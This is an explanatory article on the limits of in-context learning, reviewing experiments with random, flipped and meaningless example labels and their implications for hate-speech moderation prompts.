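# The limits of in-context learning: examples that barely matter and poor out-of-domain transfer

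## What examples in a prompt can contribute

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A user might paste in a few film reviews, each marked positive or negative, then add an unmarked review for the model to label. Before such models existed, developers usually had to train a program to sort text using a large collection of labelled cases, and they needed a new collection for each new task. A prompt takes minutes to write, which is a large part of its appeal for moderating content such as hate speech and messages from people at risk of suicide, where rules change often.

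An example is an input together with its answer. Papers also call it an exemplar, a demonstration or a shot. An example contains a good deal besides the rule that links input to answer, so it takes care to test whether a model extracts that rule and applies it to new cases, as a student does with solved exercises.

### A moderation prompt with and without examples

A zero-shot prompt has no examples. For hate speech it might look like this:

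```
Decide whether the post is hateful.
Answer with one label: hateful or not hateful.

Post: People from that country ruin every street they move to.
Label:
```

A few-shot version of the same prompt puts a small number of examples, here four, between the instruction and the post in question:

```
Decide whether the post is hateful.
Answer with one label: hateful or not hateful.

Post: The referee was blind tonight. What a useless clown.
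Label: not hateful

Post: Keep people of that religion away from our schools.
Label: hateful

Post: The new bus timetable is a disaster for night workers.
Label: not hateful

Post: Women are too stupid to vote.
Label: hateful

Post: People from that country ruin every street they move to.
Label:
```

The first two lines are the instruction. Each example pairs an input (the post) with its gold label, the answer that the dataset or the prompt's writer counts as correct. The last post, which has no label, is the test input, or query. "Post:" and "Label:" mark where an input begins and where the answer should go. Google's developer guide *Prompt design strategies* calls these markers prefixes. Longer prompts have more parts, which OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* usually puts in the order of a description of the assistant's role, instructions, examples, and any background material.

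The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of this text. In a classification experiment, the researcher typically compares the probabilities of the allowed labels and picks the label with the highest. A zero-shot classifier picks the label y that maximizes P(y | x), where x is the test input. With k examples, the classifier picks the y that maximizes P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x). The examples can affect the answer only by changing these probabilities, and they have no effect on the next prompt.

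### What the GPT-3 paper claimed

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made prompting with examples famous in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as fitted into its prompt (few-shot). The prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples.

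*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) claimed that few-shot performance improves greatly as models grow, and that at GPT-3's size it sometimes matches that of systems fine-tuned on labelled cases of the task. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, ahead of fine-tuned models that also had no access to outside documents. On Natural Questions, which draws on finer-grained Wikipedia knowledge, examples raised the score from 14.6% to 29.9%, but a fine-tuned model reached 36.6%. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) highlighted this few-shot ability as surprising because GPT-2, which was over a hundred times smaller, had mostly lacked it.

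Few-shot prompting mattered in practice because it avoided the need for fine-tuning data, which typically meant thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. A moderation team that relied on fine-tuning needed newly labelled examples whenever its policy changed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a conventional safety classifier infers the policy from labelled content without ever seeing the policy itself, so a new policy means retraining.

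Brown and colleagues' second argument bears more directly on unfamiliar inputs. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities in it and then do badly on other data. They suggested that a few examples in a prompt give the model less opportunity to learn such regularities. They did not test this, since they did not fine-tune GPT-3 and so could not compare the two methods on the same model.

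### Four kinds of information in an example

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) separates four things that a set of examples can convey. The moderation prompt above contains all four.

- **The label space**, meaning the set of allowed answers. Here the instruction already names both labels, so the examples only repeat them. In a prompt without an instruction they would be the sole source.
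- **The kind of input.** The four posts are short, informal and in English, and two of them are ordinary grumbling.
- **The format.** An input comes first, then a label and nothing more.
- **The input-label mapping**, the rule that connects inputs to their correct answers. An insult aimed at one referee is not hateful; an attack on women or on a religion is.

Examples can raise a model's score by showing it what form the answer should take, even if they don't teach it how to find the answer. LAMBADA, one of the tests that Brown and colleagues used, requires a model to predict the last word of a passage. A language model has no way of knowing that the passage must end there, so it may give probability to longer continuations that are also good English. Fill-in-the-blank examples show that the answer is exactly one word. GPT-3 scored 86.4% with several of these examples and 76.2% with none.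 With only one, it scored 72.5%, which the researchers thought might be because the model needs several examples to recognize the pattern.

Only the input-label mapping depends on each post having the right label. Swapping the labels in the moderation prompt would leave the other three kinds of information intact. This is why Min and colleagues could find that random labels did little harm even where having examples helped.

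Four examples also do little to specify the mapping. They fit both the rule that a hateful post attacks people for belonging to a group and the rule that any post mentioning women or a religion is hateful, which would wrongly label "My sister's religion forbids pork" as hateful. A model that chooses the first rule must therefore prefer it because of the instruction or its training.

Current advice from developers is consistent with this. Google recommends always including few-shot examples in prompts, and describes showing the response format as one of their main purposes. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends them mainly for steering format, tone and structure, but also for improving accuracy. It advises varying the examples enough to keep the model from picking up unintended patterns. Neither guide gives much reason to expect that a few examples will teach a difficult distinction.

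### Task recognition and task learning

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in its prompt or recognizes one it learned in pretraining, the initial large-scale training that gives a model most of its knowledge. They thought the answer varied by task. In their view, translation must be learned in pretraining, but unscrambling words, or using an invented word after reading its definition, seemed more likely to be learned from the prompt.

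Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, called the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it can already do. Film reviews followed by "positive" and "negative" are common in pretraining text, and a model that recognizes the task can apply what it learned there even if the prompt labels a glowing review negative. Formally, its prediction depends on the inputs and the labels but not on how they are paired. In task learning, the model uses the examples to acquire an input-label mapping it did not have, so the pairing is essential. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, used the same terms to study how the two abilities develop during pretraining.

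In moderation, recognition may be enough for a post that nearly everyone would call hateful. But if a sports forum counts abuse of referees as hateful, its rule departs from ordinary usage. A model relying on recognition will get these posts wrong, even if it understands that the task is hate-speech detection. To label them correctly, it needs either task learning or a written rule.

The boundary between recognizing a task and learning one is less firm than the definitions suggest. Pan and colleagues concede that a model that appears to learn a new mapping may be relating it to concepts from pretraining, which could be called an advanced form of recognition. The distinction is therefore safest as a claim about the model's behavior rather than its internal process. It describes whether the correct pairing of inputs and labels changes the predictions.

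### Two meanings of "out-of-domain"

"Out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" describe data from a different source or range than some other data. Much confusion comes from leaving the other data unnamed.

"Out-of-domain" can mean that the test input differs from the examples in the prompt. Suppose the moderation prompt keeps its four short posts, and the test input is a 600-word essay that politely argues for expelling a minority. The task is the same, and pretraining probably covered essays like this, but nothing in the prompt resembles the essay. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) defines this as a query shift, in which the test input and the examples' inputs come from different distributions.

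In the other use, the task itself differs from what pretraining covered. The clearest examples come from small models that researchers train from scratch on artificial problems. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) uses linear regression, in which an output y equals an input x multiplied by a coefficient β, plus noise. Each value of β is one task, and the model must predict y for a new x using the pairs of x and y in the prompt. If pretraining used coefficients between −1 and 1, for example, a prompt with β = 0.37 presents a new task from the familiar range, while a prompt with β = 5 presents a task from outside it. Only the second is a shift in the task distribution, so *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) refers to generalization at the level of tasks instead of samples.

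*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction, defining query shift as a mismatch within the prompt and task shift as a mismatch between pretraining and the prompt. In an intermediate case, covariate shift, the task stays the same but the inputs in the prompt come from a different distribution than those in training. For example, the regression prompt might keep β = 0.37 but use values of x ten times larger than any in pretraining. The examples and the test input would then match each other, but both would differ from the pretraining inputs. Researchers can check for these shifts exactly when they use artificial tasks, but outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, so they usually have to guess whether a prompt falls outside it.

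### Comparisons that isolate an effect

The simplest experiment compares a model's performance with and without examples in the prompt. The difference combines all the effects of the examples, and sometimes includes other effects too. On LAMBADA, Brown and colleagues worded the zero-shot prompt differently from the few-shot one, so part of the gap may be due to wording.

To isolate the input-label mapping, researchers keep the inputs and corrupt the labels. Min and colleagues replaced each gold label with a random draw from the label space. This corruption is milder than it sounds because, with two possible labels, half the random ones are correct on average, and all the labels in a four-example prompt are correct one time in sixteen. Pan and colleagues added a condition that replaces the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removes the instruction. Even these labels can carry associations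 from pretraining (they found that "0" leans negative), so they randomly reassigned symbols to classes for each prompt. Across many prompts, those associations cannot help, so a model can beat chance only by using the input-label pairs.

Min and colleagues tested the effect of familiar inputs by replacing the sentences in the examples with ones from an unrelated corpus, while leaving the test inputs unchanged. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) also changed the examples but required every one to remain correct. For example, "I can't say this film is wonderful" is a correct example of a negative review. They define an example's usefulness as the expected error without it minus the expected error with it, which can be negative even when the label is right.

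The usual test of transfer instead keeps the examples and changes the test inputs. It also needs zero-shot accuracy on both sets of inputs as a control, because the new inputs may simply be harder. Suppose few-shot accuracy falls from 90% on the original inputs to 70% on the new ones. If zero-shot accuracy falls from 85% to 65%, the examples still add five points, so their benefit has transferred fully. If zero-shot accuracy stays at 85%, the examples lower accuracy on the new inputs by 15 points.

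### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Harmful posts are rare, which makes some scores misleading. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. The counts below are invented, but they keep that proportion.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 9 | 27 |
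| Not harmful | 22 | 951 | 973 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, (18 + 951) / 1,000 = 96.9%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, 18 / 40 = 0.45. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, 18 / 27 = 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.54 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. A program that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy than this classifier, 97.3%, but an F1 of zero.

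Some papers, including Min and colleagues', use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. In this table, the easy class, "not harmful", has an F1 of 0.98, which raises the macro-F1 to 0.76. That figure is not comparable to another paper's plain F1.

Precision also depends on how common harmful posts are. If the same classifier is given 500 harmful and 500 harmless posts, and it catches the same share of harmful posts and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones as before, its precision rises from 0.45 to 0.97 and its F1 from 0.54 to 0.79, even though it is no better at telling the two apart. A classifier's score may therefore drop between a balanced test set and a live platform only because harmful posts are rarer on the platform.

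## Random labels: the 2022 experiment and its replies

In 2022, Min and colleagues randomly changed the answers in the examples they gave to models, and the models' scores usually fell by only a few points. A model that learned from examples as a student learns from solved exercises should have done much worse, so the experiment became the best-known evidence that models learn less from examples than they seem to. Two later groups repeated it with other tasks and measures and found much larger losses. Both sides ran sound experiments, and most of the disagreement comes from how they scored the answers, which tasks they chose and what they averaged.

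### Six models and two ways of scoring

The six models were GPT-2 Large (774 million weights), GPT-J (6 billion), two fairseq models (6.7 and 13 billion), GPT-3 (175 billion) and MetaICL. MetaICL is GPT-2 Large with extra training on many labelled tasks laid out as prompts with examples, which was meant to improve its in-context learning. All six models are now outdated. Even GPT-3 was the base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

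Min and colleagues ran every model with two scoring methods, and so they count twelve models. Direct scoring is the method from the previous section, which compares the probabilities of the labels after the test input. Channel scoring swaps the order. Each example's label comes before its input, and the classifier compares how probable the test input is after each label:

```
direct:   choose the y that maximizes P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)
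channel:  choose the y that maximizes P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y)
```

To moderate a post this way, one puts "hateful" at the end of the prompt and computes the probability of the post's words coming next, then does the same with "not hateful". The classifier picks the label that makes the post more probable. Bayes' theorem connects the two methods, since P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y), where x is the post and y is the label. They would always agree if the model were perfectly consistent and gave both labels equal prior probability, but real models aren't that consistent. It also matters that a channel classifier is given each label and never has to produce one.

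The test used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice. They included sentiment, paraphrase and question answering datasets, and several hate speech datasets, one of them from a white supremacist forum. Each prompt had 16 examples by default, drawn at random from the dataset's training set. For most models, the researchers drew five sets of examples per dataset. They measured macro-F1 for classification and accuracy for multiple choice, and averaged the scores within each dataset and then across datasets. Because of cost, they tested GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model on only six datasets, with three sets of examples for each.

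The default prompt had no instruction. It contained sixteen examples, each with a text, a line break and a label, and then the test input. The zero-shot prompt therefore contained only the test input, such as a tweet, with nothing to indicate that the task was classification. This is a weak baseline, and examples can beat it just by showing what the task is.

### Gold labels against random labels

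With gold labels, examples clearly improved on that baseline in most settings. Replacing the gold labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points, which suggests that training a model on prompts with examples made it rely even less on the pairing of inputs and labels.

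Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks if learning means picking up the input-label mapping from the prompt, but did if it also includes adapting to the kind of input, the allowed answers and the format. The mapping must have come from pretraining, so the models were doing what the previous section called task recognition. A developer with unlabelled posts could therefore attach random labels to them and get most of the benefit of a few-shot prompt. But in their reply to the paper's reviewers, the researchers warned that in-context learning is potentially risky for problems that pretraining did not cover, and suggested collecting labelled data and fine-tuning instead.

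With direct scoring, GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with gold labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much there. The gap between gold and random labels also varied by dataset. It reached nearly 14 points for GPT-J on financial_phrasebank, a set of sentences from financial news marked positive, neutral or negative, and was also unusually large on a few of the hate-speech datasets.

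### Random labels are not wrong labels

With two possible labels, about 8 of the 16 random labels in a prompt are correct. Between 6 and 10 are correct in about 79% of prompts, and all 16 are wrong in only about one prompt in 65,536. With four possible labels, about 4 of the 16 are correct.

Under random labelling, hateful and harmless posts are equally likely to carry the label "hateful", so the prompt gives no evidence for or against the ordinary meaning of the word. A model that can already recognise hate speech can still apply the label as it would without the examples. Random labels therefore test whether a model needs the prompt to supply the mapping from posts to labels, but not whether it would keep its own mapping if the prompt contradicted it.

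Min and colleagues varied the share of correct labels down to zero on nine of the datasets, using MetaICL and GPT-J. Even with every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the improvement from examples in classification and 100% in multiple choice. (If gold examples had raised a score from 40 to 50, keeping 92% would mean a score of 49.2.) GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification, where it still did better than with no examples. So the pairing of inputs with labels had some influence on GPT-J, which random labels had partly concealed.

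Random labels can also change how often each label appears in the prompt. If nine posts in ten are harmless, drawing labels evenly makes "hateful" far more common in the prompt than in the data, and a model may then predict it more often. Some of the apparent effect of wrong pairings came from this change in proportions. When the researchers drew random labels in their true proportions instead, GPT-J's average performance loss under channel scoring fell from 5.0 points to 3.5, and MetaICL's from 1.9 to 1.3.

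### Taking the examples apart

If the pairing of inputs with labels contributes little, something else in the examples must account for the gain. To find it, Min and colleagues removed one feature of the examples at a time, again testing MetaICL and GPT-J on nine datasets.

They first replaced the example inputs with sentences of similar length from a corpus of news articles, so a prompt for classifying tweets might contain a line about a lithograph in very good condition. The labels stayed random. Comparing the results with those for random labels on the proper inputs isolates the value of showing the model the kind of text it will have to judge. Scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and scoring method and hardly changed in the fourth, MetaICL with direct scoring. In multiple choice, GPT-J with direct scoring did worse than with no examples. The researchers'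 explanation for the drop is that a language model predicts best when the preceding text resembles what follows, as it usually does in pretraining.

The next experiment tested the label space by keeping the inputs and replacing the labels with random English words, using as many distinct words as there had been labels. A sentence about rising revenue might be labeled "unanimity". Neither this condition nor the random-label condition has a correct mapping, so the difference between them comes from seeing the real answer options. Direct models lost 5 to 16 points, while channel models lost 0 to 2 and occasionally improved. This fits how the methods work, because a direct model has to produce the label and benefits from having seen what labels look like, while a channel model is given the label.

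To test the format, the researchers removed either the labels or the inputs from the examples. Either change brought performance close to or below the level without examples. Keeping the pairs preserved most of the gain, even when their content was poor. Random news sentences with random labels preserved 95% of MetaICL's gain in classification and 82% in multiple choice under direct scoring. Under channel scoring, proper inputs labelled with random English words preserved between 75% and 87% of the gain, depending on the model and type of task. Much of the benefit apparently comes from the alternating sequence of text and answer, which prompts the model to continue it.

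The overall pattern held with hand-written templates, which phrase the task as a question or add a word such as "Sentiment:", and with different numbers of examples. As the number of examples varied, the loss from random labels stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points, except in classification with only four examples, where it was 4.4 points. Scores barely rose beyond eight examples, with either gold or random labels. This is what one would expect if models only need to see the format, the inputs and the answer options. If they learned the mapping from the examples, more examples should help.

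### How an average can hide the labels

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that this pattern was too general a reading of the data. They repeated the test on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and with GPT-NeoX, a model of 20 billion weights. They kept the 16 examples but used direct scoring and reported accuracy first. They also set the share of correct labels to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% and fitted a straight line to the results:

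```
accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)
```

The slope β₁ is called the sensitivity. A slope of zero would mean that label correctness makes no difference to accuracy. Across the datasets, the slope was as high as 0.309, a difference of about 31 percentage points in accuracy between all labels wrong and all labels right.

Some of their results for GPT-J appear below, as percentages of correct answers. "Shuffled" means the gold labels are redistributed among the 16 examples, which breaks the pairing between inputs and labels but keeps the proportion of each label.

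| Dataset | No examples | Gold | Shuffled | Random | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 75.5 | 90.3 | 64.0 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| TREC (types of question) | 21.6 | 49.2 | 30.4 | 28.1 | 17.9 |
| financial_phrasebank | 29.6 | 71.0 | 44.8 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| tweet_eval-hate | 42.7 | 59.7 | 54.4 | 54.7 | 44.0 |
| hate_speech18 (forum posts) | 89.5 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 64.0 | 14.0 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 52.7 | 53.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 | 44.6 |

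On the film reviews in SST-2, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 37 points, leaving it far below its score with no examples. On RTE, the drop was less than 3 points. The average drop of about 20 points is far from both results. RTE is also a two-way task on which GPT-J scored only 54% with gold labels, so it was close to guessing throughout. Yoo and colleagues found across their datasets that where sensitivity to labels was low, the model usually could not do the task. An average over many such tasks will make labels seem unimportant, even though it shows only that the models were failing. Neither SST-2 nor TREC was among the 26 datasets of the original experiment.

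The scoring method matters as much as the choice of task. On financial_phrasebank, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points in macro-F1 with channel scoring in the original experiment. With direct scoring, Yoo and colleagues measured a loss of 36 points in macro-F1 and 51 in accuracy for the same model and dataset, though the prompts differed slightly. In their experiments generally, channel scoring made models less sensitive to the labels, as did correcting for a model's built-in preference for certain labels and describing the task more fully in the prompt. A moderation prompt that states its policy should therefore depend less on the labels of its examples than these bare prompts did.

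The effect also depends on the model, with no simple pattern. GPT-NeoX lost only about 3 points on film reviews, where GPT-J had lost 37. In some conditions, results varied by 10 or 20 points depending on the examples drawn, so single entries in such tables deserve some caution.

Yoo and colleagues proposed a second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, which compares the loss from random labels with the whole gain from examples:

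```
GLER = (gold − random) / (gold − no examples)
```

For GPT-J on TREC, the ratio is 21.2 / 27.6, or 0.77, so about three quarters of the benefit depended on correct labels. On film reviews it is 36.7 / 14.8, or 2.5, because random labels harmed performance. The researchers cap the ratio at 1, which makes harm look the same as losing the whole benefit.

Their most striking case, hate speech, is also their weakest. On the forum posts, GPT-J's accuracy dropped from 80.5% with gold labels to 14.0% with wrong ones. But nearly nine in ten of these posts are labeled "not hateful". Always giving that answer would score 89.5% in accuracy and 47.2 in macro-F1, which is exactly what GPT-J scored with no examples. With gold labels its macro-F1 was 47.9, so it had learned almost nothing from the examples about recognizing hate. When every label is wrong, the number of posts labeled "not hateful" in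 a prompt falls from about 14 of 16 to at most a couple, and GPT-J seems to have followed the new proportions. The shuffled condition supports this reading. Shuffling breaks the pairing between posts and labels but keeps the proportions, and accuracy was 87.7%, higher than with gold labels.

Yoo and colleagues suspected this and reran the hate-speech sets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. Sensitivity fell to 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. Random labels also hurt performance on tweet_eval-hate, where the tweets are more evenly divided, lowering macro-F1 by about 7 points in GPT-J and 12 in GPT-NeoX. These losses are much smaller than the collapse that accuracy suggests on the forum posts, but larger than the original average of 2.6.

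Macro-F1 understated the effect on financial news, while accuracy overstated it on the forum posts, so the choice of metric can mislead in either direction.

### What accuracy leaves out

In the second reply, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) argued that accuracy and F1 both miss changes in a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 after gold examples and 0.60 after random ones. Its answer is right both times, so accuracy doesn't change, but the log likelihood (the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) falls from −0.05 to −0.51.

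They tested the Falcon, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 families, with up to 70 billion weights, on nine classification tasks. A model makes a prediction at every position in a prompt, including the positions of the examples' labels. The prediction at the fifth label is in effect a four-shot prediction, so a single pass through a long prompt gives results for every number of examples from zero to the maximum. They averaged these results over 500 random sets of examples. They drew their random labels from the labels in the training data, which keeps the label proportions roughly the same and avoids the confusion that affected the hate-speech results.

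LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. The log likelihood of the correct label fell by 0.51 on film reviews, 0.80 on news topics and 0.34 on posts from a white supremacist forum. Assuming natural logarithms, a fall of 0.34 means that the label's typical probability dropped to about 71% of its former value. Smaller models also did worse in almost every case where gold examples had beaten guessing. The differences in accuracy were harder to see. Only one Falcon model, with 40 billion weights, lost much accuracy on film reviews. LLaMA models lost accuracy more often and sometimes did no better than guessing.

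Whether this matters depends on the use. A moderation system that takes the more probable label might behave much the same, but one that removes a post only when the model's estimated probability of a violation is at least 90%, and sends the rest to a human, would behave very differently.

Kossen and colleagues offer four reasons why the original experiment found so little effect. It did not measure probabilities, it fixed the number of examples at 16, all but one of its models were small, and performance on some tasks may have been close to chance. The second reason is not entirely fair, since Min and colleagues did vary the number of examples and saw no growing effect, though only with MetaICL and GPT-J. With LLaMA and Falcon, random labels did more damage as the prompt got longer. The third reason is plausible, although Yoo and colleagues had found that sensitivity stopped rising at about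 6 billion weights.

A model that becomes less confident after seeing random labels may only be imitating the noise in the prompt. The random-label test can therefore show that labels influence a model, but not that the model can learn a new mapping from good ones. To test for such learning, Kossen and colleagues built a task that no pretraining data could contain. They took private messages between two of the paper's own authors and asked the model to identify who had written each one. Pretraining may have taught the model that people have different writing styles, but it could not have taught it how these two people write. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and every model except the small instruction-tuned Falcon beat guessing. This is task learning, and it contradicts the strong claim that models cannot acquire a mapping from a prompt. The paper also found limits to this learning.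 For example, models remained less certain when labels contradicted what pretraining had taught them.

### Replications on models of 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the finding that examples provide much of their benefit by showing the format and the answer options, but not the broader idea that correct labels are unnecessary. Most of the direct repeats of the experiment use small open models, so they provide limited evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

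The clearest confirmation comes from audio. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of audio clips in prompts for two models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. On all the core tasks, the models followed the required output format as well as before. The researchers concluded that these models mostly use examples to identify the possible labels and the output format, as the 2022 paper had argued for text.

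*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports replicating the original result on base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. But in a task with four possible answers (dog, cat, bird or fish) and eight examples, random labels reduced accuracy from 78% to 73% in Llama-3.2-1B, from 78% to 46% in Pythia-1B and from 92% to 45% in Qwen3-8B. The last two drops are hard to describe as "barely" hurting accuracy. With eight random draws from four labels, the correct answer is missing from the prompt about one time in ten, which can account for only a small part of such losses. When all eight examples carried the same wrong label, accuracy dropped to zero in all three models, because they treated the labels in the prompt as the complete list of possible answers. The label space shown in the prompt, which the 2022 ablations had found to help, can therefore also reduce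 accuracy.

A model may also gain little from correct labels but still do worse with incorrect ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) examined designs that differ from the standard transformer, including state-space models, which carry forward a compressed running summary of the text. Two small models, Zamba2-1.2B and Mamba2-1.3B, improved only marginally with correctly labeled examples but got significantly worse when every label was wrong. Anyone who compared only correctly labeled examples with no examples would have concluded that these models ignored the labels.

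The number of examples matters more than the 2022 ablation suggested. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) gave models faulty worked solutions to reasoning problems. Four or five faulty solutions made little difference, but 40 cut accuracy roughly in half on two of the tasks. Worked solutions are a different kind of example from labelled posts, but the result agrees with what Kossen and colleagues saw in longer prompts. Prompts in 2022 were short because models could not read long ones. That constraint has largely gone, so a test with a few examples may no longer predict the effect of many.

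For the strongest models the evidence is indirect. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) gave models a task description that might be unreliable, along with examples that could confirm or contradict it, but did not randomize labels. When the prompt explained what would be true if the description were wrong, models that reasoned before answering relied less on a description that the examples contradicted. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the predictions of a reference method that weighs both the description and the examples. Models that do this are using the content of their examples, so random labels would presumably affect their answers.

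Developers also choose examples differently now. In 2022 the examples were a random sample, but many systems now search a store of past decisions for the cases most similar to the new one, which makes each label far more informative. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, classified reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, giving the model the 20 most similar reports from a pool of about 21,000. On average, three quarters of those 20 shared a single label. Taking the most common label among them, without using a language model, recovered about 90% of the improvement that retrieval brought to Mistral-7B. When the researchers kept the retrieved reports but systematically reassigned their labels, F1 (weighted by category size) dropped from 0.78 to 0.41 in Mistral-7B and from 0.81 to 0.40 in Llama-3.3-70B. These figures are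 not directly comparable with those of 2022, because the relabelling was consistent rather than random. They do show that a moderation team that retrieves its own past decisions as examples cannot assume that mistakes in them will have little effect, particularly if the same mistake recurs.

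## Reversed and meaningless labels

Flipped labels are a sharper test than random labels because they consistently contradict what the model knows. Every bad film review in the prompt is labelled "positive" and every good one "negative". Given a new bad review, a model that relies on pretraining will still answer "negative", while one that follows the examples will answer "positive". The other version of the test uses meaningless labels, such as "foo" for "negative" and "bar" for "positive", so only the examples show which is which.

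### Model size and instruction tuning

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) ran both tests on five model families, all now outdated. Three came from OpenAI: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), the instruction-following InstructGPT models, and Codex, which was trained on code. The other two were Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 or 540 billion weights, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions). Each prompt had 16 examples per class, and the tests used 100 inputs from each dataset.

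The flipped-label test used six datasets with two labels each, including the hate-speech set ETHOS. The researchers flipped a growing share of the example labels, from none to all, and always scored the answers against the true labels. A model that is normally right 90% of the time should therefore drop to 10% when every label is flipped, if it learns the reversal perfectly. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because a model can get it by guessing, always giving the same label, or following the examples half the time.

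The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with no labels flipped. When all of them were flipped, its accuracy fell to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed answer in more than three quarters of cases. Small models hardly changed their answers and often stayed at or above chance. Even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about chance.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They counted all the GPT-3 models as "small" because none of them flipped its predictions when the labels were reversed, which comes close to defining size by the result. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers assumed their order by size. PaLM was the only model family in which they knew that the models differed in size alone, and it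 had three sizes.

Instruction tuning made the models less likely to reverse a label's meaning. PaLM's accuracy with fully flipped labels fell as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Tuning also helped the models learn the labels "foo" and "bar". Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6% and nearly matched PaLM-62B. The researchers think instruction tuning improves the learning of new mappings but strengthens reliance on the meaning of labels even more. This can't be true of all instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002 was also tuned to follow instructions and readily reversed its labels.

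The reluctance to follow flipped labels can also be reversed. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, which forces them to use the examples. The tuned models followed flipped labels about as well as models without instruction tuning, or better, although the extra training included no flipped labels.

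### Learning which label is which

Meaningless labels separate task recognition from task learning, the two abilities described in the first section. Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure task recognition and abstract labels, such as numbers or letters, to measure task learning. They tested GPT-3 and Meta's OPT (350 million to 66 billion weights) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) models on 16 classification datasets, including some for detecting toxic language.

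Accuracy with random labels was well above chance and stayed roughly flat across model sizes and numbers of examples. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance and the smallest OPT model about 5. Accuracy with abstract labels started lower but rose with both model size and number of examples. Small models did about equally badly however many examples they saw, but the largest models with 32 examples did much better with abstract labels than with random ones. GPT-3 and OPT-66B needed only 16 examples with abstract labels to match their accuracy with gold labels, which LLaMA-65B never quite did. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more steeply for classifying sentiment than for the harder task of deciding whether one sentence implies another.

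Wei and colleagues saw the same trend when they used "foo" and "bar" as labels. On ETHOS, two earlier Codex models performed at chance, while code-davinci-002 exceeded 80% accuracy. PaLM's accuracy on that dataset jumped between 8 and 62 billion parameters, but on textual entailment it jumped only at 540 billion.

Together, the two papers show that it is harder for a model to override a label's usual meaning than to learn a meaning for an abstract label. GPT-3 with 175 billion weights could learn what an abstract label stood for but could not reverse "positive" and "negative". Kossen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in LLaMA and Falcon models, which usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even when the prompt held as many examples as would fit.

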